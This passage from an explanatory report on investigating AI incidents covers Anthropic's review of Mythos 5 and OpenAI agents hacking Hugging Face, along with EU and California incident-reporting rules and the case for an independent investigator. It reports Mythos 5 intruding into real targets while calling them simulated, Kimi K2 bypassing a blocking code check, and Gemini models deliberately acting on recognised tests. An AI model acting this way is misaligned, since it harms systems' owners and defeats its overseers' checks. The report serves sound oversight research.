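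The fifth method examines activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. One tool turns them into a paragraph of ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, this paragraph contained a sign that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. Words such as "probably" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

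These results are hard to interpret because the first tool can produce false descriptions. When it describes a model as "building a justification for continuing", it may also be describing the text accurately, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Comparing the internal research model's answers helps a little. The model often said it would not attack a real target, then carried on. The researchers found a stable sign of rationalisation in only 10 of 210 such answers (under 5%), and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

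Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and its staff could not check every classification. It is therefore most confident in comparisons between conditions. A grader that is too strict is probably too strict in both conditions, so the difference between them may still be informative.

### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its first account on 30 July, a week after it began searching. It attributed the incidents mainly to an operational failure. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that Claude believed this.

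In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Resampling had shown that Mythos 5 would continue even after writing that its target might be real, so a false belief that the target was not real could not fully explain its behavior. Anthropic said it made the mistake partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

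Publishing quickly was a problem only for the explanation of the cause. The central facts published in July have held up, including the open connection, the prompt's false statement and the three intrusions. Mishap boards report facts and analysis in separate sections, and an AI company could publish the two at different times. Anthropic could have announced within a week what had happened and left the cause open until it had run its tests.

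Even in September, the company said it trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising after the July mistake, since both methods depend on the model's own account and it was mainly resampling that showed the first explanation to be inadequate.

### What reruns can and cannot replace

| Mishap board | Review of an AI agent | Main difference |
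|---|---|---|
| Reads telemetry | Reads the transcript | Written reasoning can omit or misstate a cause |
| Interviews witnesses | Asks a copy of the model | The copy has no memory beyond the transcript |
| Tests similar hardware | Reruns the same model | Reviewers can repeat the event hundreds of times |
| Simulates the flight | Simulates the tools | The model may notice |

JPL's board had to test the legs of a different lander and got six measurements from its closest match. An AI company can use an exact copy of the model if it has kept one. For example, Anthropic could still question the early version of Opus 4.6 involved in the January incident.

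An AI agent's surroundings can be hard to preserve for an incident review. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misbehaviour, points out that reviewers need at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live websites that have since changed. Another model can imitate the websites, but it may get them wrong.

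A model may also behave better or worse than usual if it recognises a test. The essay cites research on Gemini models that worked out which misaligned action a test was designed to detect and then took it on purpose. This problem is especially difficult for the Claude incidents because Anthropic wanted to know what a model does when it wrongly concludes that its surroundings are simulated, and in a simulated rerun that conclusion is correct.

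An incident review can derive several predictions from each possible explanation of a failure, as the essay does with the model Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to save a small change to a program, but an automatic check blocked it because of old errors elsewhere in the code. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions and bypassed the check. If it was avoiding work, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the instructions, it should sometimes have advised others to leave the errors alone, but it never did.

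The researchers then tested for concealment by letting the model choose how widely someone would review its work. The model was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating. They concluded that it was lazy but found no substantial evidence that it was trying to deceive anyone. They are less sure of the second conclusion, because the model might have recognised or misunderstood the test.

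The repair depends on whether the failure was a mistake or deliberate subversion. If an agent deletes monitoring code by mistake, a filter that requires approval before each deletion may be enough, but an agent that deletes it deliberately may look for a way around the filter.

### Duties to report and keep records

The European Union and California require the developers of the largest models to report certain incidents. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations pose it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. California's law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

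| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Report goes to | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| First report | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
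| Later reports | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The developer may amend its report |
| Records | Incident documentation for at least five years | Unredacted versions of published safety documents for five years |

The code calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. When the code was still a draft, Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to use.

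SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and raises catastrophic risk.

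The Claude incidents probably fall outside this definition, since they caused no known injuries and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The European rules are harder to apply, because the Act requires serious harm, for example to property or health, while the code mentions cyberattacks in its five-day category.

California's $1 billion threshold is 500 times the $2 million cost at which NASA declares a Type A mishap. NASA also records close calls that cost almost nothing, because the same fault may do more damage next time. An AI company that records only what the law requires would have no record of most of its close calls.

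### Negotiated access

Neither law creates a standing board to investigate AI incidents and publish their causes, although the AI Office can demand documents and access to a model. For now, outside investigators depend largely on what each company agrees to.

OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and METR took no payment. METR's remit excluded earlier incidents during training, as well as OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs. A mishap board with similar limits could have explained why Mars Polar Lander's engines stopped, but not why testing had missed the flaw.

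Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. Both sides can agree to extend the initial eight-week term, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would be able to use internal systems much as employees do.

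Investigators who are given access to evidence may not be free to publish it. When Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, the company could have removed any passage or blocked the review altogether, though it did neither. Newer terms let METR disclose whether Anthropic has removed anything important. They applied in November to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. As with NASA's summary of the DART collision, readers cannot fully check the conclusions.

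### The case for an independent body

A public body with legal powers would not have to negotiate its access. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader called for the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The commenter wrote that if companies refused, the law should compel them to grant it after sufficiently severe incidents.

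*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an agency with two main powers after an incident. It could obtain the documents and model access needed to find the cause, and it could require all relevant developers to fix the weakness. A company investigating its own incident cannot require other developers to fix anything. Anthropic can change its own test environments, but it cannot make OpenAI change the ones OpenAI uses, even though OpenAI's models also broke into another company's systems.

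Developers also have weak incentives to share what they find, and nobody outside can check their analysis. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders who see only the finished model come in too late, since the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. It recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo is becoming such an evaluator, so it has an interest in this arrangement, but the point about timing doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

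Cost is one objection. Investigators need computing power for reruns and people who understand the models, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack this expertise. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but that money has to cover all its work, not only incident investigations. An investigating body could limit the expense by taking only a few cases. METR suggests that companies log incidents systematically and that outsiders investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. NASA similarly scales an inquiry to the class of the mishap.

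Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential, because transcripts can contain users' private information, details of unrepaired security flaws and methods that competitors could copy. These reasons justify limiting what an investigator publishes more than what the investigator can read. ESA's board examined material covered by American export rules, then released a shorter public version of its report. But if only a few people can see the evidence, the public has to trust them, so the investigating body would need its own safeguards. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or reporting regularly on trends.

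The hardest problem is finishing a review quickly enough. When Anthropic published its September assessment, it was already testing Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model involved in its most serious incident. An inquiry that takes a year may explain the behaviour of a model that few people still use. Some of its findings would still matter, because an open internet connection or a broken command for ending a task can affect any model. To study causes inside the model, investigators may have to do their reruns within weeks, so they need an agreement on access before the incident happens.
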